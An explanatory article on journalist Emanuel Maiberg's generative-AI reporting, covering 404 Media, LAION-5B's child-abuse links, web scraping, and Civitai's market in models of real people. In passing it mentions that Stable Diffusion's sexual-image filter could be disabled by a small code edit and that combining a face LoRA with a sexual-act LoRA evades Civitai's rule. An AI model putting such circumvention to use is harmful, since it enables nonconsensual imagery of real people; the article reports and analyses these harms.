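# Emanuel Maiberg's reporting on generative AI communities, datasets and games

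## Maiberg's career, subjects and sources

Emanuel Maiberg is a technology journalist who writes about how people use generative AI, software that produces images, text, music or computer code on request. He worked as an editor at Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, for about eight years. In August 2023 he and three Motherboard colleagues started 404 Media, a subscription news site that they own. His AI reporting covers websites where people share image-generating models and where some users make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. It also covers the data that companies gather to train AI, and the arrival of generative AI in game studios and software teams. He wrote many of the articles on his author page with a colleague.

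### From games writing to 404 Media

Maiberg came to AI reporting through video games. Ahmed (2023), in *Motherboard exec editor Maiberg to depart*, lists freelance work for The Atlantic, Mashable, Macworld and the games outlets IGN and GamePro, a job as editorial assistant at the research and media company Inside Network, and a degree from California College of the Arts. Maiberg also wrote for PC Gamer. The magazine's list of his articles, *Emanuel Maiberg*, is mostly previews and expansion-pack news, but it includes an investigation of companies that sell cheating software for online games. The investigation opens with a customer service worker at one of the biggest sellers, who at first took Maiberg for another customer. Some of his AI stories also start from the position of an ordinary user of the service.

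Sources differ on when Maiberg joined Motherboard. Ahmed says he arrived as weekend editor in May 2016, but 2015 show notes for Radio Motherboard, the site's own podcast, list him as "Weekend/gaming editor" and as one of the staff who discussed the game Fallout 4 when it came out that November. Perhaps May 2016 marks a change of contract. He later became news editor, then managing editor, then executive editor. An undated Motherboard masthead lists him as managing editor alongside the other future founders of 404 Media: Jason Koebler as editor-in-chief, Joseph Cox as senior staff writer and Samantha Cole as staff writer. The founders' biographies at 404 Media credit Maiberg with leading the Motherboard team for "the better part of a decade", which is generous, since he started as weekend editor and Koebler was editor-in-chief for six years.

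*Emanuel Maiberg*, a promotional speaker biography, also lists a Writers Guild award nomination and a shared journalism prize from the "Electronic Freedom Foundation", presumably the Electronic Frontier Foundation. His 404 Media biography mentions neither.

Vice Media went bankrupt in 2023 and its former lenders bought it. Koebler and Maiberg left after the sale, and about three weeks later, on August 22, they launched 404 Media with Cole and Cox. Subscriptions cost $10 a month or $100 a year, and the founders took no venture capital, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Vice Staffers Launch New Tech Outlet Weeks After Bankruptcy Sale*. In an interview with the New York news site Hell Gate, excerpted by Talking Biz News, Cole said the founders preferred the term "journalist-owned" to "worker-owned" because they did not yet know what the arrangement would be once they hired people. All four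 were still there on November 30, 2026, when 404 Media published an announcement under their joint byline.

In their launch statement, 404 Media's founders promised to report from inside the communities they cover, on the grounds that the people a technology affects understand it better than a company's publicists do. They also blamed venture capital, growth at any cost and high overheads for the failure of new media companies. Their view of venture capital is relevant to Maiberg's stories because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) repeatedly appears in them as the backer of companies he criticizes. The founders' lack of neutrality about such funding doesn't make the stories wrong. The statement also advertised a first-day article on an AI community producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Jewish Business News' *Former Vice Media Staffers Found 404 Media*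 (2023) credits the AI porn story on the new home page to Maiberg.

Emanuel Maiberg's stated interests are "little known communities and processes that shape technology, troublemakers, and petty beefs". His 404 Media author page lists about 400 posts, including podcasts and party recaps. One is about volunteers at OpenStreetMap, a free map project, who were fighting Pokémon Go players for drawing fake beaches on its maps to catch a rare creature.

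### How image models and LoRAs work

An image model such as Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, learns from pictures paired with captions. During training, a program adds random noise, similar to television static, to a picture and feeds the result and the caption into a neural network. The network predicts what noise was added. The program compares this prediction with the actual noise and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, so that the next prediction will be closer. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights link words in captions, such as "beach" or an actor's name, to the visual features that tend to appear in the matching pictures.

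To generate an image, the program works in the other direction, starting with pure noise and a typed description. It subtracts some of the noise that the network predicts and repeats this, typically for a few dozen steps, until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which is why a gaming PC can run it. Because the network has learned features more than whole pictures, it can combine things that never appeared together in training, such as one person's face and another person's body. The contents of the training set therefore matter a great deal. Stable Diffusion was trained largely on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. 404 Media has also covered the contents of LAION-5B.

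A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a request, check an image before the user sees it, or ban the account. None of that works once the model's weights are on the user's own computer. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off with a small edit to the code. A company also can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Microsoft deleted its text model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 after realizing that nobody had put it through "toxicity testing", but 404 Media reported that copies were already all over the internet.

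The other thing people can do with a downloaded model is teach it something new. Retraining all of Stable Diffusion's weights, of which there are around a billion, takes serious hardware. LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021 for language models, avoids most of the cost. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W untouched and adds a correction to it:

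W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the "rank", is small, often 8 or 16. Training changes only B and A. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 12,288, about 2% as many. So training a LoRA for one face or one drawing style takes perhaps a couple of dozen pictures and a home graphics card, and produces a small file that other people can load alongside the base model. A real person's social media account usually has enough photographs.

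This makes it hard to say who is responsible. One company releases the base model, a stranger trains the LoRA on someone's photographs, a website hosts it, another company may rent out the computers that run it, a payment processor handles the money, and a user types the request. In much of his reporting, Maiberg works out which companies are involved. One article on his author page is about Salad, a firm that gave gamers in-game Fortnite costumes in exchange for the use of their idle PCs, and used some of those PCs' capacity to generate pornography.

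### What the articles rest on

A lot of the reporting starts in public forums and comment threads, or on Discord, a chat service whose servers are often open to anyone with a link. When Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, exposed its users' identity documents, 404 Media quoted the thread on the anonymous forum 4chan where people urged each other to grab the files. Such a thread is good evidence that something is happening and of how the participants talk about it, but poor evidence of scale, since people boast under pseudonyms and five busy accounts can look like many people. Threads can also disappear, as the 4chan one soon did, and readers then depend on what the reporter saved.

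Data from the platforms helps establish scale. Model-sharing sites show how often users have downloaded a file, and Meta publishes a searchable library of the ads it carries, so an outsider can check a claim like the one in the April 2024 article *Instagram Advertises Nonconsensual AI Nude Apps*. Such "nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. An ad's presence in the library proves that Meta ran it. A download count is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what people did with the file, and the platform chooses which numbers to publish.

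According to 404 Media, leaked planning papers for Microsoft's AI assistant Scout set out a plan to "make people addicted" to the tool before adding new features. The papers establish that someone at Microsoft put the phrase in a plan, but not how senior that person was or whether the product team acted on it. Leakers also choose which documents to leave out. The same caution applies to the internal papers of OctoML, a company that supplied computing to the model-sharing site Civitai.

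Maiberg also runs tests himself, and these are probably the most distinctive part of his method. He used a loophole in music distribution to place AI-generated songs on a real artist's Spotify page. He also built a news site on which ChatGPT reworked articles from 404 Media, WIRED and The Verge. When 404 Media introduced a podcast about it, it explained that the aim was to show how easily anyone can set up such a click farm. Tests like these make it hard for a company to deny that something is possible, but one success doesn't show how many other people do the same, and the company may close the loophole the next day.

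Academic studies can supply measurements that a reporter's test lacks, but reporters who rely on them may also repeat their errors. Maiberg's author page includes a story about this problem. The publisher of *Nature* retracted a paper on the benefits of ChatGPT in education after it had been available to teachers and officials as evidence.

Interviews with people who say a technology has harmed them come closest to the promise in the launch statement. Software developers, for instance, told 404 Media that AI tools were making them worse at thinking. Such people are the best available witnesses to what happened to them, but they are less reliable on what caused it or how common it is, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer a reporter's call. The founders claim that Amazon drivers know more about workplace surveillance than a publicist does. This seems right about the effects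 of surveillance, but less obviously right about why the company installed it.

The stories are strongest when one kind of evidence supplies what another lacks. In 2026, 404 Media hid a tracking device in a shipment of rare books to find out which AI company was buying them, and the shipment ended at an Amazon facility. The tracker could show little more than the building's location, but in a separate interview, an employee gave an inside account of the facility, where Amazon scans and destroys books for AI training.

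### Present harms and longer-term risk

These articles are mostly about harms that people have already suffered and, usually, who made money from them. Often a rule should have prevented the harm. 404 Media reported that an a16z-backed startup was selling thousands of "synthetic influencers" to manipulate social media, in clear breach of every major platform's policy on fake accounts. Civitai blamed a "configuration issue" after 404 Media found users making nonconsensual sexual videos on its site.

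The Instagram story is stronger than a report that users broke a platform's rules, because Meta was being paid to show the ads. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, some will always break the rules, so finding that they do is not much of a discovery by itself. The story also seems to have had some effect. Apple removed several nudify apps from its store directly after a 404 Media investigation. Google later banned ads for services that make sexually explicit AI images, even where the ad itself is tame, though that change is less closely linked to the reporting.

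Maiberg writes far less about long-term risk. Of twelve consecutive posts on his author page from the spring of 2024, six concern AI-generated sexual images and one concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. That post, dated April 17, 2024 in 404 Media's *Archive*, reported the closing of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. In its summary line, 404 Media wrote that the institute had "taught the world to fear existential AI risks" and was now "finished".

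That wording makes the concern sound like a fashion that had ended. The Future of Humanity Institute itself attributed its troubles to growing administrative friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. If that is right, the closure reflects university politics and has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. The institute also said its work extended well beyond AI, to forecasting, moral uncertainty and the ethics of human enhancement.

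This is too little evidence to infer Maiberg's own views. He shares the byline of "How to Talk About AI Doom" (Cole and colleagues, 2026), the September 11, 2026 edition of the staff column *Behind the Blog*, but its four contributors wrote separate, labeled passages, so the title can't be taken as the opinion of any one of them. Cox wrote about the anniversary of the 2001 attacks, and Cole about how the makers of Barbie responded to them. An interest in present harms also doesn't rule out worry about later ones. The WizardLM 2 episode, in which a company skipped a safety test and then could not take the model back, would trouble someone worried about catastrophic misuse at least as much as someone worried about abusive text.

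In 2026, 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious* covered a paper by Alexander Lerchner, a senior staff scientist at Google DeepMind. Lerchner argued that no computer system will ever be conscious because of the nature of computation, not because the engineering is unfinished. In his view, a program can simulate experience, but experience is a physical state that software cannot create. The philosophers 404 Media consulted thought the argument was sound but old, and it does have precedents. John Searle wrote in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The story opens by contrasting the paper with DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis's prediction that artificial general intelligence will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The two don't really conflict, because Hassabis was talking about what AI will do, and a machine could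 transform the economy without being conscious.

The article's account of how the company handled the paper is better supported. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), Lerchner stated that his findings did not represent his employer's views. The Verge's *From ChatGPT to Gemini* reports that this disclaimer moved to the top of the paper, and the DeepMind letterhead disappeared, after 404 Media asked for comment.

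## Training datasets and web scraping

In September 2022, a month after the public release of Stable Diffusion, Motherboard published "ISIS Executions and Non-Consensual Porn Are Powering AI Art", an article about LAION-5B, the list of captioned web images used to train the model. Chloe Xiang explained the story in the site's podcast episode *AI Art is Powered by ISIS Executions and Non-Consensual Porn*. It is unclear how much of the article is Maiberg's work. The complaint is that image models need billions of pictures, which developers take from the open web, and that the open web includes execution videos and sexual images whose subjects never agreed to publication.

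That same month Spawning, a company founded by artists, opened Have I Been Trained, a free site where anyone could search LAION-5B. The artist Lapine found private medical photographs in the dataset. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, Lapine's doctor had died in 2018, and the artist assumed that someone then stole the pictures and put them online. A search like this proves that LAION-5B lists an image, but not that a particular model was trained on it, since developers often use only part of a dataset. It is also weak evidence of how common such images are.

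### Links and images

LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset, stresses that it offers links and no images, including in its public statement on the Stanford study described below (LAION, 2023). Each entry contains a picture's web address, caption and dimensions, and a few machine estimates, such as how likely the picture is to be explicit. A developer downloads the list and then runs a program that fetches the pictures from those addresses.

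LAION can delete an entry, but the picture stays on the original website and on the computers of everyone who has already downloaded it. The Decoder thought Lapine had little chance of getting even the entry deleted, because LAION handled such requests only when identifying data, such as a name or address, accompanied the image. The Stanford researcher David Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. A model may therefore have learned from pictures that nobody can now find through the list.

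404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) includes 2021 messages from LAION's Discord server. In them, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that image licenses probably didn't apply because LAION wasn't distributing the images. But he also guessed that distributing a link to child abuse imagery "can be deemed illegal". US law bans stored data that a computer can convert into such an image, but it is unclear whether a web address counts.

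LAION had to download pictures to check that the captions matched them, so "only links" is an incomplete description even for copyright purposes. When a German stock photographer objected to the use of his work, LAION billed him $979 for making an unjustified claim, and he sued. A Hamburg court found for LAION in 2024, ruling that it had copied the picture for scientific research.

### Counting the abuse images

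People in the field had long suspected that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but nobody had measured it. In the US, searching for such images is a crime, even for research. In August 2022 a user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, reported an entry that seemed to describe child abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers answered that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found another suspicious caption, tipped off Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms.

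In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) worked out a way to count child abuse images without looking at them himself. He started with entries that LAION's own software had marked as probably explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each picture, reduces it to a short code, or hash, based on how it looks, and compares that code with those of known abuse images. Resized copies can still be matched because they get nearly the same code. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such material, then confirmed or rejected the matches.

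LAION had published a numerical description of each picture's content, and pictures with similar subjects have similar descriptions. Thiel used these to search for the pictures most similar to the confirmed matches, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, and ran those through PhotoDNA too. The Canadian check mattered early on because an unrelated photo among the confirmed matches would have made this search return more photos like it.

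PhotoDNA can recognize only images that someone has already reported. To find unreported ones, Thiel used a classifier from the child safety organization Thorn and sent its strongest results to Canada. He also compared exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This method misses an image if a single pixel has changed, but it is fast enough to cover billions of entries.

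Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, about one in every 1.8 million entries, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them. He considered the 3,226 a significant undercount because of the dead links and gaps in the lists of known images. He told Hendrix that the true figure was perhaps 30 to 50% higher, an estimate that follows fairly directly from the dead links. His "gut feeling" was that it was two to five times higher.

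Samantha Cole appears to have written 404 Media's article on the study. The AI Incident Database's copy shows no byline, but a user called samleecole submitted the article to the technology forum Slashdot (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). There is no sign that Maiberg worked on it. The count came from Stanford, which had shared the study before publication, and not from 404 Media's own reporting. The article mainly added Discord messages showing that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk two years earlier.

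### What the models learned

Thiel wrote that the amount of CSAM he found did not necessarily mean that it drastically changed the models' output, though "it likely does still exert influence". Until then, researchers had generally assumed that a model could make abusive images by combining what it had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. That ability would remain even if every abuse image were removed from the training data.

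Some of the abuse images appear many times in LAION-5B. Models are more likely to reproduce images that are repeated in their training data, so a model trained on the dataset might generate new images that resemble a particular victim. Measuring how the abuse images affect a model would require training two otherwise identical models, one without those images, and comparing the results. Thiel did not do this, and the law would make it very hard for anyone else to do so.

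Some of the coverage went further than the study. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) stated without qualification that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce abusive pictures. 404 Media's follow-up, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), reported that any model trained on the dataset "was trained on abusive material". But a developer who used a filtered selection of the dataset could have avoided all of that material.

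Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and adjusted them afterwards to reduce remaining problems. It also pointed out that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, the one that most concerned Thiel. But Thiel told Hendrix that developers trained the first models on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the explicit category where he found most of the CSAM. The filters on Stability AI's own service don't affect downloaded copies of the models. Filtering the training data would address the problem much better, but the company didn't specify what it had removed.

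404 Media corrected its initial report that Google's products used LAION-5B. Google had replied that only its first Imagen research model, which it never released, had used any LAION data, and that the data came from an earlier, smaller dataset.

Thiel did not want readers to conclude that open datasets were the problem. He could check LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and he suspected that the secret datasets behind other companies' models had similar contents. This seems right, and it means the most transparent developer took most of the blame. But publishing the dataset also had a drawback, because LAION could not recall the copies.

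### The withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION said it had a "zero tolerance policy" for illegal content and had filtered it out before release. Thiel gave LAION some credit for trying but said its filter relied on poorly chosen keywords. A child safety organization could have helped LAION remove every known illegal image while it was assembling the list.

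LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he hadn't contacted LAION. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the press, and here the flaw was a public list of links to abuse images. But the seven-month wait over the Hugging Face report makes it less certain that a private warning would have worked quickly.

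Hugging Face told 404 Media that it scans uploads, relies on users to report problems and would act against datasets found to contain links to CSAM. It added that a list of links is harder to police than a set of images, which is true because a scan of the uploaded file finds only text. The company's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, had earlier written that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none. They probably couldn't have found much without access to lists of known images.

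Thiel came to think that cleaning the dataset might be impossible. If LAION published a new version with a few thousand links missing, anyone could compare it with the old one and obtain a directory of abuse images. He told 404 Media that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download.

On August 30, 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion entries. It had compared the original dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian center and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study, and hid these removals among tens of millions of other deletions. One version omits about 65 million entries, and a stricter one omits 176 million, including most of the sexual material. Researchers have to state their affiliation to get either version. LAION also deleted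 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information.

LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper limit only on links to images that these organizations already knew about by July 2024, and exact fingerprints miss altered copies. LAION therefore overstates its case when it says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of links. Thiel supplied 3,114 fingerprints, which produced only 1,714 matches, and LAION doesn't explain the difference. The wider deletions probably removed many of the images that the fingerprints missed. They also better address the worry about models combining concepts, because the stricter version contains far less sexual material of any kind.

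Thiel praised the clean-up and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" already in circulation, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed its old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. Runway called this a planned retirement, though a Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available.

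### How companies collect the data

Maiberg's own articles on training data are mostly about how companies obtain it. In June 2024 he reported on the early days of Perplexity, an AI search company, in 404 Media's *Perplexity's Origin Story*. Its founders wanted a demonstration for investors, so they built Bird SQL, which turned plain English questions into database queries about Twitter, such as which accounts two celebrities both followed. To get the data, they set up fake academic accounts and had AI write research proposals for them.

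This comes from Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, who told the story on Lex Fridman's podcast. His admission is good evidence that it happened, although founders do embellish their origin stories. According to a column on TechYes, the accounts used the data access that Twitter offered to researchers. If so, the company deceived Twitter about who was asking, and "scraping" is a loose word for what it did, since the term usually means copying pages without any such arrangement. The company also used the data for a search tool, not to train a model. Maiberg called this sort of conduct standard practice in generative AI, but one company's story is not enough evidence for that claim.

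A year later he covered how scraping affects the websites being scraped. 404 Media's *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums* reports on a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, which works with cultural institutions on open access. The survey, published as *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025), received answers from 43 institutions. Of these, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of the 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data. Another seven thought bots might be contributing. Many noticed the rise only when their collections went offline.

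Bots cost websites more to serve than people do. Human readers tend to open the same popular pages, so a website can keep ready-made copies of them. Bots request everything, including pages that nobody has opened in years, and the server has to fetch each one from main storage. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, calculated that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Some bots also ignore robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask bots to stay away, or send requests from hundreds of addresses under changing names.

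Weinberg warned that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer, so the figure of 27 out of 43 doesn't represent libraries and museums in general. Few had tracked bots before the trouble started, and they can't tell what a bot is for if it hides its identity, so blaming AI companies is partly guesswork. The survey is better evidence that the problem exists in many places than of how large it is. Requiring visitors to log in might help, but most of these institutions put their collections online so that anyone could see them.

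Some site owners have turned to Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after scrapers overwhelmed her code server. In July, Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* that Anubis had been downloaded nearly 200,000 times and that its users included UNESCO and the video software project FFmpeg. Before showing a page, Anubis gives the visitor's browser a small puzzle. *What Is Anubis?* (Pim, 2026) describes the puzzle as easy to check but hard to solve. The browser combines a piece of text from the server with a number, runs the result through a scrambling function called SHA-256, and tries new numbers until the output begins with enough zeros. If the site requires four zeros in base 16, this takes 16⁴, or about 65,000, attempts on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation.

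Anubis makes a person opening a page wait a moment, but a bot that has to solve a new puzzle for each of millions of requests uses a lot of computing. This should discourage careless scrapers, though a rich AI company that badly wants the pages can pay for the computing. The headline's claim that Anubis is "saving the internet" rests largely on a download count.

By 2026 Maiberg was also covering the trade in printed books. He reported that ISBNdb, a company that keeps records of books' ISBNs, was offering to find books for AI developers. Orders could range from 1,000 to a million books, according to Fortune (2026). Maiberg reported that old books are attractive partly because they contain no AI-generated text. In August 2026, 404 Media tracked an order of about 1,000 books to Amazon, according to Willison (2026).

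The title of 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* perhaps makes the books sound rarer than most of them were. Workers at Amazon's warehouse in Las Vegas start by scanning each book's barcode or ISBN. One bookseller told Maiberg, in a passage that FlowingData quotes, that the big orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. The bookseller suspected that AI companies were working through the whole list of ISBNs. If that is right, the buyers want one copy of every book with an ISBN, and other copies exist of most of the books they destroy. Anthropic, which also buys and scans books, says it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones.

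## Sites that share image models: findings, effects and criticism

### The supply chain

Maiberg's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, published on 404 Media's first day in August 2023, argued that nonconsensual sexual imagery had a supply chain. People scraped photographs from particular Reddit communities, trained models on them and shared the models on Civitai. Other sites let anyone use such models to generate pictures on rented cloud computers. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at Berkeley, told 404 Media that the problem was as old as deepfakes but that easier tools now threatened "anyone with even a modest digital footprint".

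Civitai allowed models of real people and models of sexual acts, but it banned sexual images of real people. The weakness in this rule is that a user can add two LoRA corrections to the base model's weights at once:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

If the first correction teaches the model a person's face and the second teaches it a sexual act, the combined weights can produce a picture of that person in that act, although nobody trained a model on such a picture. Users typically made these pictures on their own or rented machines, where Civitai couldn't see them. The site could therefore have enforced its rule perfectly on its own pages and still have supplied both corrections. 404 Media also found forbidden images on Civitai and its Discord server, so the rule wasn't fully enforced there either.

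In the 2025 404 Media podcast episode *ICE's Backdoor Into a Nationwide AI Surveillance Network*, Maiberg compared Civitai to the most important block in a Jenga tower, because members of the Telegram and Discord groups he had joined kept linking to its models. These links are good evidence that the groups depended on the site, but they can't establish what share of all such imagery came from it.

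### Bounties and the OctoML messages

By October 2023 Civitai had introduced bounties, which let users offer virtual currency for the best model or image made to their request. In November Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* that many bounties were for celebrities and influencers, almost all women, and that at least one was for a person with no significant public presence online. An Instagram influencer who was the subject of a bounty told him it was "beyond hurtful". The same month, he covered Civitai's $5.1 million funding round, led by a16z, in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*.

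Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) later measured the bounty system in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, citing Maiberg's article to describe it. They collected 4,847 bounties from its first 14 months and found 323 requests for real people, 290 of them for women. Maiberg was right about who the targets were, but requests for real people made up only about 7% of the bounties. The share may have been higher in the first weeks, when he was looking.

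Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. This is probably an undercount, because the AI model that sorted the requests refused to process very explicit pictures, so the researchers could give it only the accompanying text. A request that isn't openly sexual can also produce a LoRA that someone later combines with a sexual one. Civitai's reminder that images of real people must be safe for work was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests.

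OctoML ran Civitai's image generator on Amazon's servers. In December 2023, 404 Media reported, based on leaked Slack messages, that OctoML thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography" but decided to keep working with Civitai. Maiberg wrote in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* that on the day that report came out, Civitai began blocking prompts that paired certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. To keep children out of the images, Civitai also began adding an "embedding", a small file that steers a model's output, to every request with a mature theme.

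OctoML then put its own filter on all explicit images. It had at first indicated that it would stay with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, but it ended the relationship within days. Civitai soon told users that it had found a possible replacement for OctoML and that explicit images might return the next day. When 404 Media tested Civitai's celebrity filter, the filter blocked requests for two very famous singers but let through requests for other celebrities.

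### The 2025 ban and the reuploads

In spring 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of legal but extreme sexual content. It also stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai's processor dropped the site despite the changes, and card payments stopped on May 23, as Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

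Civitai then announced, in its *Policy Update* (2025), that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025), Maiberg reported that people in a Telegram group for nonconsensual pornography urged each other to download the models, then complained that many were already gone. One prolific creator said the removals "really affect me". But Maiberg doubted that the ban would slow the group down for long, since a model's creator could upload it elsewhere. He also pointed out that automated systems would struggle to recognize a model of someone who isn't famous.

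Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had scraped Civitai for a study, gave Maiberg a spreadsheet of at least 50,000 models of real people that the site had since deleted. It listed each model's name, its old link and an exact fingerprint of its file. Volunteers on Discord had meanwhile been copying models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that a search there for a celebrity's name found nothing, and they kept an index on a separate website. Maiberg looked up the deleted models in that index and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, as he reported in July in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

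This is among his best evidence, because the researchers' list and the archivists' index came from people with opposite aims. The article's subheading is worded less carefully. It describes all 5,000 models as "used to generate nonconsensual sexual content", but nobody knows what users did with each one, and Maiberg himself mentions two models of Vladimir Putin that could be used for satire.

Maiberg also wrote that nothing in Hugging Face's content policy explicitly forbade models of real people. Two months earlier, *Deepfakes on Demand*, by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), had quoted a clause of that policy against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and concluded that every model of a real person probably broke it. Either the policy had changed or Maiberg was too lenient with the company.

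Hugging Face didn't answer Maiberg. A week later, the AI news site Transformer followed up with *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* A Hugging Face spokesperson responded by inviting people to report anything that broke the rules. Transformer sent a list of links, and Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up. One of those left up was of an actress and referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face also left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open.

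### How much of Civitai was pornography

Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, has long disputed 404 Media's portrayal of the site. In late 2023 he told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the outlet's figures were misleading. Its figure of 60% for content unsuitable for work came from 50,000 images made in June 2023, when the generator was still in internal testing. Maier said that users were by then generating 3 million images a day and that less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13" or above, as Goldman recounts in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*.

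Maier's objection to the old sample was fair, but his own figure of 20% looks less accurate. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined more than 40 million images from the site and found a disproportionate rise in explicit content. 404 Media reported that the vast majority of the images in their data were pornographic. Civitai's embedding provides a rougher check. It was meant only for requests with mature themes, and by the evening of its first day the site had applied it to over 1.4 million images, nearly half of Maier's daily total. The trigger may have been oversensitive, and people don't post everything they generate, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between nearly half and 20%.

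Maiberg covered the Zurich data under the headline "a16z-Backed AI Site Civitai Is Mostly Porn, Despite Claiming Otherwise". Whether "porn" is the right word depends on how explicit an image must be to count. Ghosh and colleagues found that 43% of the bounties had at least one example image that Civitai rated R or higher, a category that starts at partial nudity and graphic violence. Only 17% had an image with the top rating, which covers overtly sexual or disturbing pictures.

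The Oxford study provides the best independent count of the models themselves. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. They examined about 2,000 models of real people more closely and found that 96% were of women. Some of the people labelled celebrities were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

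The Oxford researchers' press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, described the models as intended for making nonconsensual sexualized images. The tags only partly support this. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and 46 models were tagged "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to avoid such words. The tags therefore probably understate how many models were intended for sexualized images, but they are not proof of that intent for the other 85%.

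### Hosts and users

Maier told Goldman that he had grown up Mormon and did not much like pornography. He defended hosting it with the biblical parable of the weeds, in which servants leave the weeds in the field because pulling them up would uproot the wheat. His technical version of the argument has some merit, because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, so hobbyists who train it on explicit anatomy can also improve other things, such as the hands it draws. He thought these volunteers had improved image models more than Stability AI had with its hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a few bad actors made the whole community an easy target.

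Defenders of open models can add that a host can't see what someone does with a file at home, and that a ban on all likenesses also removes satire and people's models of themselves. Openness also makes a site easier to study. The Oxford, Zurich and Indiana researchers could count Civitai's models and bounties because the site was public, and nobody can do the same for a private Telegram group.

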